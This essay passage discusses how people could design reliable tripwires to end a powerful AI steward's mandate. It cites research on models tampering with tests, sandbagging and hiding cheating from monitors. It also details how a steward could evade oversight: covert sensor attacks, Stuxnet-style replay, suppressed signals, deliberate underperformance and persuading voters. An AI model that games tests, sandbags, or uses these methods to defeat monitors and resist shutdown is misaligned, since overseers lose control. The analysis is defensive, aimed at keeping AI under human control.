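Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or hide the result once it is known. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its example, a central bank usually issues an honest report, but sometimes the country's leader secretly dictates it, and a firm that reads the report can't tell which has happened.

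People may ignore a correct warning if they suspect that the steward controls the inquiry. Say they arrange an otherwise perfect inquiry but think there is an even chance that the steward can dictate the result, in which case it will always report danger. A report of danger then raises their estimate from 30 per cent only to about 46 per cent, and they end the mandate anyway. If the danger was real and the report honest, they have ignored a correct warning. In this example, a warning persuades people only if they think the chance that the steward controls the report is no more than three in seven. An honest steward would therefore have a good reason to want an inquiry that it couldn't influence.

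The obvious remedy is for people to design the inquiry themselves, preferably before the steward takes over. They could also choose at random which places to examine. The steward could still influence the findings by advising them on what is feasible or what would waste time, and some of that advice would probably be good.

### Who chooses the auditor

People can't examine everything, so they might send auditors, and then it matters who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and could buy a report for less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

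Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
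- They sent an independent agency to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Repeated measurements showed that under the existing system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported emissions below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a factory that seemed to comply by a wide margin would have attracted attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to file such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

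With random assignment and central payment, a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy made a further difference in the second year. The surprise checks, which tested auditors much as secret test orders test DNA providers, may also have been essential.

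A mandate could copy all of these measures. People would keep a pool of human auditors, assign them by lottery, pay them from a fund the steward couldn't access, and send other people to repeat some of their measurements. This would be much better than letting the steward recommend its own inspectors.

Independent auditing of a steward would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where a factory could offer an auditor little more than money and future business. A steward might influence an auditor's career, or the medical treatment of an auditor's child, without mentioning the audit. The independent agency in Gujarat also had its own instruments and knew how to use them, whereas human auditors might lack both the instruments and the skill after years of stewardship.

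### How current AI systems treat measurements

Companies and outside evaluators have already seen AI systems interfere with measurement, or evade it, in less dramatic settings than a steward's.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that leading models sometimes raised their scores by tampering with the code that tested or timed their work.

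For a steward, the equivalent would be to tamper with the program that compares the readings with the tripwire's threshold.

An AI can also mislead people by doing badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), the evaluator Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test after letting them find a document stating that a very good score would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. Some of the models deliberately gave wrong answers and scored lower than when a good score carried no such penalty.

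The set-up resembled a termination tripwire because the models would have lost some of their powers if they had scored above a threshold. A steward could underperform in a similar way, perhaps for reasons it considered good. For example, if it believed that ending the mandate would get people killed, it might search less hard for evidence that the danger had passed, and people would see only an inconclusive report.

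Training can also teach an AI to conceal what it is doing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to stop writing about cheating but kept doing it. China's targets had similarly encouraged local officials to report clean air. Training a steward by penalising it whenever it reports a breach of its mandate might well reduce the reports without reducing the breaches.

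None of these findings involved an AI with power over people. METR's models were doing set tasks, and Apollo Research had built its tests to give models an incentive to misbehave. Only some of the models Apollo tested underperformed on purpose, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A future steward might be far more trustworthy, and its designers would presumably insist on that.

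The findings show that an AI can undermine a measurement without wanting power, and that the people in charge may not notice. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a steward's readings just because nobody has found a motive for it to lie.

Apollo Research compared how models performed when a good score would have bad consequences for them and when it wouldn't. People could test a steward in a similar way by giving it pairs of similar satellite images, describing one as a rival's data centre and the other as its own, and comparing its counts of the cooling units with human counts. If it made more mistakes on images it believed showed its own sites, people would have evidence of bias without having to understand its reasoning. The descriptions would have to be believable, though, and a steward with access to worldwide surveillance would probably recognise its own buildings.

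## When the steward changes the conditions being measured

A steward can mislead people without falsifying readings by changing the conditions that the instruments measure. It might do something forbidden and cancel the traces that reach the sensors. It might openly create conditions that keep a tripwire from firing. Or it might satisfy the wording of a tripwire while defeating its purpose.

### Hiding a change from the sensors

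Control engineers, who design the systems that run power grids and waterworks, call a hidden change of this kind a covert attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who alters the command going to a machine, calculates the effect on the sensor readings, and subtracts that effect from them.

Suppose a mandate limits one of the steward's data centres to 10 megawatts, and people check this with a thermometer that measures how much the centre warms its cooling water. Each megawatt warms the water by 2 degrees, so they expect 20 degrees. The steward secretly draws another 5 megawatts. The water now warms by 30 degrees, but the steward subtracts 2 × 5 = 10 from the reading, and people see 20. With a gain of G, a permitted input of u and a secret addition of a,

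reading = G(u + a) − Ga = Gu

which is what people would have seen if the steward had obeyed. A stricter alarm wouldn't help, because there is no discrepancy to detect. Falsifying the thermometer alone would only have given people a wrong number, but here the steward also has half as much power again.

The trick requires an exact model of the system. If the true gain is 2.2, people are used to seeing 22 degrees. At 15 megawatts the water warms by 33 degrees, the steward subtracts 10, and the reading is 23. A good thermometer would reveal the extra degree. But an attacker can learn how a system behaves by recording its inputs and outputs, as Ding, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Application of the unified control and detection framework*. A steward that ran the data centre would have years of these records.

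People also need a good model, since they can only notice a discrepancy if they know what to expect. Nobody can predict the world's electricity use to within a fraction of a per cent, so a steward could hide a project that used so small a share, because the difference would fall within the normal error of the forecasts.

To hide a change, the steward also needs access to every sensor that would register it. A thermometer in the river downstream, owned by people and unknown to the steward, would reveal the change. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025) shows which sensors an attacker must control, which isn't always all of them. In one example, a system has two inputs and two sensors, and each input affects only one sensor. An attacker who controls both inputs but only the first sensor can hide any change to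 the first input, though not every possible change. Similarly, protecting a sensor at one data centre wouldn't expose a secret project at another.

A cruder version doesn't need a model. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts how the Stuxnet worm sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop while it drove the centrifuges fast enough to destroy them, so operators in the control room saw a plant running normally.

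### Adding a secret to the signal

One defence is a watermark, something added to the system that the attacker doesn't know about. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's version, people add small, secret random variations to the commands they send. Accurate sensor readings will show the effects of these variations, but a recording of old readings can't contain the effects of the current ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under certain conditions, any distortion that escapes detection must have an average power of zero, even if every sensor reports false readings.

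That would be an excellent guarantee for people living under a steward, but it assumes that the machines carry out commands faithfully, which they don't in a covert attack. Say people secretly raise the permitted power from 10 to 11 megawatts as a test. The steward adds its usual 5 megawatts, the water warms by 32 degrees, and the steward subtracts 10 degrees to report 22, the correct reading for 11 megawatts. The watermark survives because the steward removed only its own contribution. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) acknowledges this weakness, although it also describes situations in which an attacker can't make such additions.

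Another kind of watermark alters the reading instead of the command. A filter at the sensor transforms the reading before sending it, and a matching filter at the other end reverses the transformation. In the simplest case, the sensor multiplies the reading by a secret number, say 1.5, and people divide the signal by 1.5. The steward's 15 megawatts would then produce a signal of 45. If the steward subtracts 10, people receive 35 and calculate 23.3 degrees, not 20. To escape notice, it would have had to subtract 15, but it didn't have the secret number.

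The steward could soon work out what the filter does, though. If it took its own measurement of the water and got 30, it could compare this with the signal of 45. Real watermarks of this type are harder to work out because the filter's output can also depend on past readings, but people would still be wise to change the filter regularly. They would also have to keep it where the steward couldn't inspect it, so the site would need at least one protected device.

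Taheri and colleagues propose encoding commands before sending them and decoding them at the machine. Under certain conditions, one secure command channel and two secure sensor channels are then enough to prevent covert attacks, even by someone who knows the code. They demonstrated this in a simulated flight control system. People could probably protect three channels at one site, but the proof applies to a system with known, linear equations. People would also have to keep the steward away from the decoder, which would be at the machine.

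### Making the reading true

Watermarks and protected sensors don't help when the steward changes the condition being measured, because the reading is still accurate. Suppose the steward's mandate ends once 20 organisations have enough compute to check its work without its help. The steward has authority over large chip purchases, and it rejects or delays enough of them on safety grounds to keep the number at 12. People count the organisations themselves and correctly get 12, so the mandate continues.

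Delaying a defence would work just as well. Suppose hospitals would normally be protected a month before attackers get a new hacking ability. A steward that tests security updates before hospitals can install them could add two months of testing. The protection would then arrive a month too late, and a tripwire based on this margin would correctly show that the hospitals still weren't safe.

A steward could also prolong its mandate just by doing its job slightly worse than it can. If the mandate ends after three years without a successful attack, the steward can stay indefinitely by letting one minor attack through every couple of years.

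Each of these decisions might be honest, since some chip purchases are dangerous, some updates need more testing, and no guard stops everything. To know whether the steward was manipulating the indicator, people would have to know what it would have done if nothing had depended on the reading. They can sometimes get evidence of this by checking whether its behaviour changes when the indicator approaches the threshold.

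Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a pattern like this in American air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, on dates that it publishes before the year begins. A site costs about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 if it measures daily. Counties that exceed the legal limits face expensive restrictions on their industry, so they have a reason to be cleaner on the days when the sites measure. Zou used 13 years of satellite data to check the air on the other days.

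Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and at other sites it disappeared when the monitor was retired.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate this. On monitored days, cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less. Nobody had to tamper with a monitor, because the air around it really was cleaner. Zou could detect the gap only because the satellites also covered the days when the monitors were off and the counties had no influence over the satellites.

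Random monitoring dates would have made this much harder, but the EPA had rejected them because of the administrative cost. People should pay that cost when an AI is the steward, although the steward could still anticipate an inspection if it noticed the inspectors preparing to travel.

### Meeting the letter of a criterion

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give the familiar wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

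Volkswagen is an unusually clear example. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure.

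Volkswagen's cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments worked properly, and the exhaust they measured was clean. In 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* reports that an independent analysis led regulators to the software. The EPA then extended its tests to the road. Testing in ordinary conditions works well against software that can recognise only one laboratory procedure, but it would be less reliable against a steward that could recognise almost any test.

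*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which an indicator can lose its connection with a goal. All of them could affect a termination tripwire:

- Regressional: the indicator is only roughly correlated with the danger, so the first year in which it crosses the threshold may just be a lucky one. Requiring several years in a row helps.
- Extremal: the correlation holds in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones. Electricity use might be a good guide to compute until somebody builds far more efficient chips.
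- Causal: changing the indicator doesn't change the danger. If owners register their secret chips under false names, the number of unregistered chips falls and the world is no safer.
- Adversarial: somebody deliberately exploits the difference between the indicator and the goal, as Volkswagen did.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. When extreme differences are fairly common, the best scores can come from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and optimising the measure can damage the goal. A tripwire may be somewhat safer than a score that an AI tries to maximise, because nobody gains by pushing the reading far beyond the threshold. But a capable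 steward would be good at finding the rare situation in which the reading doesn't reflect the danger.

People who want the mandate to end can exploit a criterion too. Suppose a steward loses its powers over compute after three years in which inspectors find no unregistered data centre larger than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Forty owners could each keep an unregistered site of 900 and have 36,000 between them. They might want the steward gone because they plan to train a dangerous AI, or because they dislike being governed by a machine. In either case the tripwire would fire while the danger persisted. The people writing a criterion therefore have to protect it from the steward's opponents as well, some of whom may be helping to write it.

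### Forecasts that make themselves true

Performative prediction is the general theory of measurements and predictions that change their own subject. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Similarly, when a traffic service reports an empty road, drivers fill it. A prediction can also help make itself true. When a video site predicts that somebody will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it.

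In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows if someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, there is at least one forecast for which

p = R(p)

so it comes true even though publishing it changed events.

More than one forecast may turn out to be accurate because of how people respond to it. Suppose the steward forecasts the chance that people will be able to manage without it in ten years. If it forecasts 10 per cent, governments might not bother to train their own inspectors, which would make that figure correct, whereas a forecast of 90 per cent might lead them to invest heavily and make the higher figure correct instead. The steward could honestly publish either figure, but only the higher one leads towards the end of its mandate.

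An excellent forecasting record doesn't show that the steward has left events alone. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however strongly the predictions influence them. Such forecasts can pass every test of average agreement and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting the existing world better) from steering (pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict). Data collected under one forecaster are generally not enough to determine what would have happened under another.

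*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating this as Goodhart's law under a new name. One difference that matters for a steward is that a forecast can change what happens even when nobody is trying to manipulate anything.

### Whether the steward can reach every useful indicator

All this suggests a general argument against tripwires on the danger:

1. An indicator is informative about the danger only if the danger affects it.
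2. The steward's task is to control the danger.
3. Whoever controls the danger can influence whatever the danger affects.
4. So the steward can influence every informative indicator.

The first premise is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes the idea that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a cause. An indicator can therefore be informative because it measures a *cause* of the danger. For example, a count of AI chips can indicate secret training because training requires chips. A steward that only intercepted attacks would have no influence over the chip factories.

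A shared cause can be useful in the same way. A hostile government's ambitions might lead it both to start a secret weapons programme and to recruit unusual numbers of virologists. If the steward shuts down the programme but the recruitment continues, people have reason to think the government would restart the programme.

This is a real weakness in the argument, but a broad mandate would remove it. Goertzel's Nanny could block technologies, and a steward that licensed chip factories or vetted virologists would also influence these causes.

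The second premise holds even if a steward can reduce the danger but not increase it. To keep its mandate, the steward only has to reduce the danger less than it could, for example by letting a preventable attack happen.

As for the third premise, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent can cause only what lies downstream of its decisions. If the steward's decisions affect the danger and the danger affects an indicator, the indicator lies downstream, which makes influence possible but not certain. For example, if the steward cuts the number of attempted attacks from ten a year to five, an indicator that records only whether there were any attempts won't change. Facts fixed before the steward took over, such as old sales records, are also beyond its influence, but they become less informative every year.

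A steward with broad powers could therefore influence most of the indicators worth watching, but it wouldn't fully control them. A steward that can move a reading by 5 per cent can't save its mandate if the reading is at half the threshold. It can if the reading is near the threshold, which is where Zou's counties made their greatest efforts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss "performative power", a measure of how far a digital platform can steer its users through its predictions. Before granting a power, people could similarly estimate how far the steward could use it to move each indicator in a year. If the estimate is 10 per cent, they should treat any reading within 10 per cent of the threshold as undecided and investigate.

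Some changes are also slow, expensive or conspicuous. Training a virologist takes years. To keep 30 per cent of the world's compute while the total grows, a steward would have to acquire 30 per cent of all new chips, and people who kept the sales records would notice. But delays and omissions are easy to make and hard to see, so the best indicators are those the steward could distort only by doing something large.

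The steward's designers might also remove its reason to distort the conditions being measured. *Agent Incentives* (2021) considers a system that recommends articles and is rewarded for clicks, so it may benefit from changing its users' opinions to make them click more. If its designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Similarly, if a steward's objective counted only catastrophes during its present term, a longer term wouldn't help it. But it would have no reason to care what happened after the term ended. It might use up defences that its successors needed, or delay a catastrophe instead of preventing it.

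Narrowing the steward's mandate is a more dependable remedy. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) defines an index for each actuator (a part of a system that acts on the world, such as a valve). The index is the smallest number of sensors and actuators an attacker must control to misuse that actuator without leaving a trace. Adding another actuator to the system never raises the index and may lower it. Each new power given to a steward could likewise make its existing powers easier to abuse unnoticed.

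*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different argument. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises an objective that leaves out too much of what people want. But if people limit the agent's capabilities enough, they can find an imperfect objective that makes things better than they are now. A steward that only supervised DNA providers could still influence the results of secret test orders, but it would have little power over chip sales or hospital security. However, it would also protect the world from fewer threats.

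People could also use several indicators, since a steward would find it harder to move them all. Milošević and colleagues show that an extra unprotected sensor adds at most one to the number of components an attacker must control to go unnoticed, and sometimes nothing. That number can also change abruptly. In one example, an attacker can't use an actuator unnoticed as long as it has even a faint effect on a protected sensor. If that effect disappears, the attacker can use the actuator unnoticed without controlling anything else.

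The benefit of using several indicators depends heavily on the rule that combines them. Assume that the danger has passed, that there are five indicators, and that the steward has a 10 per cent chance of holding back each one, independently of the others. If the mandate ends only when all five cross their thresholds, the steward can stay by holding back any one of them, and has a 41 per cent chance of doing so. If any three are enough to end the mandate, the steward must hold back at least three to stay, and its chance is under 1 per cent. The three-of-five rule also makes it easier for the steward's opponents to end the mandate too early, since they need to push only three indicators past their thresholds.

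These figures depend on the indicators being independent. Chip sales, data-centre construction and electricity demand are not, because a steward that restricted chip production would hold back all three. A better set would combine quantities with different causes, such as the number of chips, the results of secret DNA orders and the time hospitals take to install security updates. At least some of those causes should be outside the steward's authority.

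## Who ends the mandate, and what happens when no signal comes

Even well-chosen indicators will sometimes produce no signal that people can trust. Instruments break, auditors disagree, and a steward might hold back a report. People would have to choose in advance a default rule for what happens to the mandate in these cases.

### Three default rules

The choice of rule determines what a steward would have to do in order to stay.

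| Default rule | What a steward that wants to stay must do | What could end the mandate too early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mandate continues until a signal of safety arrives | Suppress the signal | A false signal of safety |
| The mandate ends unless independent evidence of danger keeps arriving | Forge the evidence or cause danger | A broken instrument or a well-hidden danger |
| The mandate expires on a set date unless people renew it | Persuade the people who vote | A deadlocked vote or a hostile minority |

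Suppressing a signal is the easiest of these tasks. The steward could dispute a calibration, delay a shipment of instruments or cut a cable, and all of these can look like accidents. Real accidents would also prolong the mandate. But this rule rarely ends the mandate too early, since someone would have to fake a signal of safety and get people to believe it.

If the mandate depends on evidence of danger, the steward has to produce something that people can examine, which is riskier for it than staying silent. But the rule also gives the steward a reason to preserve some danger. The mandate could also end by accident. If people's instruments fail to deliver a usable report in one year out of 20, the chance of an accidental ending within ten years is about 40 per cent. Ending the mandate only after two missing reports in a row cuts that chance to about 2 per cent, provided the failures are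 independent. They wouldn't be if somebody who wanted to remove the steward was sabotaging the instruments.

If the mandate has an expiry date, the steward has to convince people to vote for another term. Forged evidence might help it do so, but people can refuse without proving that the danger is over. They might also fail to renew a mandate they still need, perhaps because of a quarrel about something else. If each annual vote has a 10 per cent chance of failing while the danger persists, the chance that the mandate ends prematurely within ten years is about 65 per cent.

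Rivals can also prepare for a known end date. A government that wanted to build a forbidden AI could buy the land and train the staff to be ready for the day the steward's powers lapse. This is a bigger problem with a final date, such as Goertzel's 200 years, than with a date that people can extend. If the mandate has only a 10 per cent chance of lapsing, preparing is worthwhile only if the rival would gain more than ten times the cost of the preparations when it lapsed. People could also keep the monitoring going for a year after the steward's other powers lapse, to notice anyone who had been waiting.

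Expiry is probably the best default for most of a steward's powers, because those who want the steward to stay must then act to renew them. Finke's proposed treaty would similarly lapse unless its parties agreed to extend it. But people have long put expiry dates on emergency powers, with mixed results.

### The six-month dictators

The Roman Republic relied on fixed terms to end dictatorships for about three centuries. In a crisis, a consul appointed a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, to carry out a stated task within six months. Most dictators resigned as soon as they had finished. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated a neighbouring people, the Aequi, in 458 BC and left office after about two weeks.

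The limit probably held mainly because the tasks were short, the consuls stayed in office, and the soldiers were citizens with farms to go back to, rather than because the term had a fixed end date.

Rome had no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. Then Sulla won a civil war, and while his army controlled the city, the assembly passed a law that made him dictator with no time limit. He resigned voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then again for about a year. In 46 BC he began a ten-year term, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life, a few weeks before he was assassinated.

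Neither man had to hide that his six months were over, because each got the limit changed and nobody in Rome had the force to refuse. A steward's mandate could make gradual extension harder by stating that any vote to lengthen the term applies only to the next steward. But that rule wouldn't stop a steward that nobody has the force to refuse, just as it wouldn't have stopped Sulla.

### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

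An expiry date can also fail without military force. In the early 1970s, an American senator discovered that an emergency declared in 1950, during the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976.

Under the safeguards Goitein (2024) describes in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, her testimony to the US Senate, an emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would meet every six months to consider whether to end it, and could do so by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature.

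In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that resolutions of this kind were unconstitutional. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or two thirds of both houses. It has rarely tried to end one. By 2024 it should have held more than 90 six-monthly reviews, but before 2019 its members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

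Meanwhile, renewal became routine. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported 34 emergencies in force that autumn. Goitein counted 43 in May 2024, out of 79 that presidents had declared under the Act, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48. The average emergency has lasted nearly a decade. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American hostages. Little (2025) points out that Iran released the hostages in January 1981, yet every president since has renewed the emergency.

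A president needs to give very little reason for renewing a national emergency. The 2024 notice extending the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 states that the powers must continue "because the terrorist threat continues" (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*). *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended an emergency over energy supplies in January 2026 without any further explanation.

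Missing the deadline doesn't necessarily matter either. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but presidents have kept renewing it since. Another emergency, over Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but by then the president had declared a new one that protected the same property.

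These figures make the Act look worse than it is. Of the 79 emergencies, 72 served mainly to impose economic sanctions, which presidents treat as an ordinary tool of foreign policy and often expect to last. Goitein finds that presidents have mostly ended other emergencies, or let them lapse, once the threat had passed. So an expiry date can work quite well for ending powers that few people want to keep.

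The Act's main defect is that the person who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them. In practice an emergency continues until two thirds of Congress objects, so the expiry date protects people hardly better than having no expiry date would. Goitein wants emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, and Congress to vote on every renewal.

Letting a steward renew its own mandate would be an obvious mistake, but it would be easier to overlook the conflict of interest among people who benefit from the steward. Governments that come to rely on it to police their borders or keep their budgets down may vote to renew it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

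### Raising the majority at each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop the renewal of emergency powers from becoming routine. After a terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then authorise emergency powers for about two months. Extending them for two more months would take 60 per cent, the next extension 70 per cent, and every one after that 80 per cent.

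A steward that could always persuade three quarters of a council could stay forever under simple majority rule, but under Ackerman's rule it would lose the fourth vote, less than a year after it started. The rule protects people against a steward that is very persuasive but can't persuade everyone.

It also lets 21 members out of 100 end the mandate while the danger persists. A rival government might be able to bribe or threaten that many without much difficulty. With votes every two months, even a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ending the mandate at each vote adds up to about a 45 per cent chance over ten years. Ackerman had in mind a shock that fades within months. For a danger that might last for decades, people would need longer terms and a gentler rise in the required majority, perhaps from 50 to 65 per cent over several annual votes.

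Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, accept Ackerman's scheme only as an interesting thought experiment. They mostly criticize its suspension of ordinary constitutional rights, not its rising majorities, although they think fixing such majorities by statute raises its own constitutional questions. They also complain that Ackerman doesn't make clear who would decide what powers an emergency grants. That would be a serious flaw in a steward's mandate, since people can't vote sensibly on renewing powers that nobody has listed.

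Two of their other remarks apply even more directly to a steward. They observe that a war against "terrorism" has an enemy so vague that nobody can end the war, let alone win it. They also note that events can refute an optimistic forecast about future attacks, but can't refute a pessimistic one unless it comes with a date. A steward that warned of catastrophe "at some point" could make the same case at every renewal without ever being proved wrong. People could require it to predict specific findings due before the next vote, such as how many secret laboratories human inspectors will discover.

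Any voting rule depends on voters who are able to refuse. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a human committee has formal authority over a group of superintelligent AIs. Whenever the committee objects, the AIs patiently explain why it is wrong, and the committee agrees. By July 2028 its members no longer bother to object. The AIs may well have been right every time, but the committee's approval no longer provided any protection, and raising the required majority from 50 to 80 per cent wouldn't have helped.

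The vote might work better if some voters had never dealt with the steward, much as judges keep jurors away from news reports. These voters could hear the case for renewal from humans, along with an equally well-funded case against it. They would have less expertise than a permanent committee, but also less time to get used to agreeing.

### Who certifies the reading and who can act on it

Someone also has to declare that a reading has crossed the threshold. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. By that standard, a steward that could rule a reading invalid would be sovereign, however carefully people had drafted the tripwire.

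American presidents almost have this power over emergencies. Diamond explains that courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question that judges shouldn't answer. They are more willing to decide whether a president has exceeded the powers an emergency provides, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down Trump's global tariffs in February 2026.

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes a 2025 case that closely resembles a tripwire firing with no effect. Trump based his second border emergency on an "invasion" by migrants. After crossings fell sharply, he announced that the invasion was over. Weeks later he used the same emergency to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land along the border to the Department of Defense. According to the Brennan Center, he renewed the emergency in January 2026. The president himself had judged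 that the danger had passed, but the law attached no consequence to that judgement, and nobody else was in a position to impose one.

People should name the certifiers before the steward's mandate begins and give them a deadline, such as 30 days after each reading. If the certifiers can't agree by then, the default rule should apply. They should decide only whether the reading is genuine and which side of the threshold it falls on. Otherwise they might refuse to certify an accurate reading because they fear what will happen next.

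Their ruling has no effect if the steward can ignore it, as it could after a trust-handoff. *Types of Handoff to AIs* notes that a trust-handoff may come long before AIs are making the important decisions. In the version of *AI 2027* that ends in a takeover, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but the AIs keep obeying human officials' orders for months afterwards.

A successful drill can therefore be misleading. If people order the steward to switch off one of its systems and it complies, they learn that it was willing to comply that day, but not whether they could have switched the system off if the steward had resisted. In a better drill, a team of people would cut the system's power without warning, and the drill would count as a failure if they needed the steward's cooperation at any point.

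The most dependable way to stop a steward would be to control something it needs and can't make for itself. People might design its chips to stop working unless human keyholders in several countries issue a new authorisation every month. The mandate could then expire without the steward's cooperation. The steward would need factories to build other chips, and these are among the easiest things in the AI industry to watch.

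A war that killed or scattered the keyholders would switch off the steward when the world might need it most. Spreading the keys among 100 people and requiring any 40 of them would reduce this risk, but the steward would have to win over only 40 people. The method also fails completely if people let the steward run the chip factories.

### Whether people could still do the work

Even if people trust the tripwire's reading and have a working switch, they might decide not to end the mandate because they can no longer manage without the steward.

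*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* expects people to stay busy after they hand over decisions, by advising the AIs on subjects the AIs haven't mastered, explaining human values to them and commenting on their plans. A reader's reply argues that this wouldn't be enough. Reviewing someone else's plan exercises judgement, but not the ability to think of the options, choose one under pressure and carry it out. People learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves, so those who only review would gradually lose the ability to review well.

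According to the reply, nobody would notice that reviewers had lost the ability to do the work. They can still sound competent long afterward, and nothing reveals the loss while the steward performs well. Keeping humans in training would increasingly look like a waste of money.

Attrition would do a lot of damage too. If 1,000 people can run DNA screening without the steward, and 5 per cent of them retire each year without being replaced, about 600 will be left after ten years and about 215 after thirty. Most of those 215 won't have done the job in decades.

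The reply doesn't say how people could stay competent. One possibility is to reserve a fixed share of each job for humans, perhaps a tenth of all DNA orders or the defence of one country's hospitals, and have them do it from start to finish without the steward's tools. They would probably do it worse than the steward. Someone might die because a human team missed something the steward would have caught, and continuing after that would take unusual political discipline.

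People could also measure how long they would need to take over from the steward by having a human team run one of its functions for a month every year. If the team would need 18 months to reach an acceptable standard, a mandate that can lapse with 12 months' notice is dangerous, because people would lose the steward six months before they were ready to replace it. A takeover time that grew from one year to the next would be a warning, and should count as a breach of the mandate if the steward had discouraged the training. It should not be a reason to renew the mandate, because the steward would then benefit from people becoming less able to replace it.

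### Ending the mandate in stages

Ending a mandate all at once gives the steward little time to resist, but if people have misjudged the danger, they lose all their protection. Removing one power at a time limits the damage from a mistake, especially if people can restore the power quickly.

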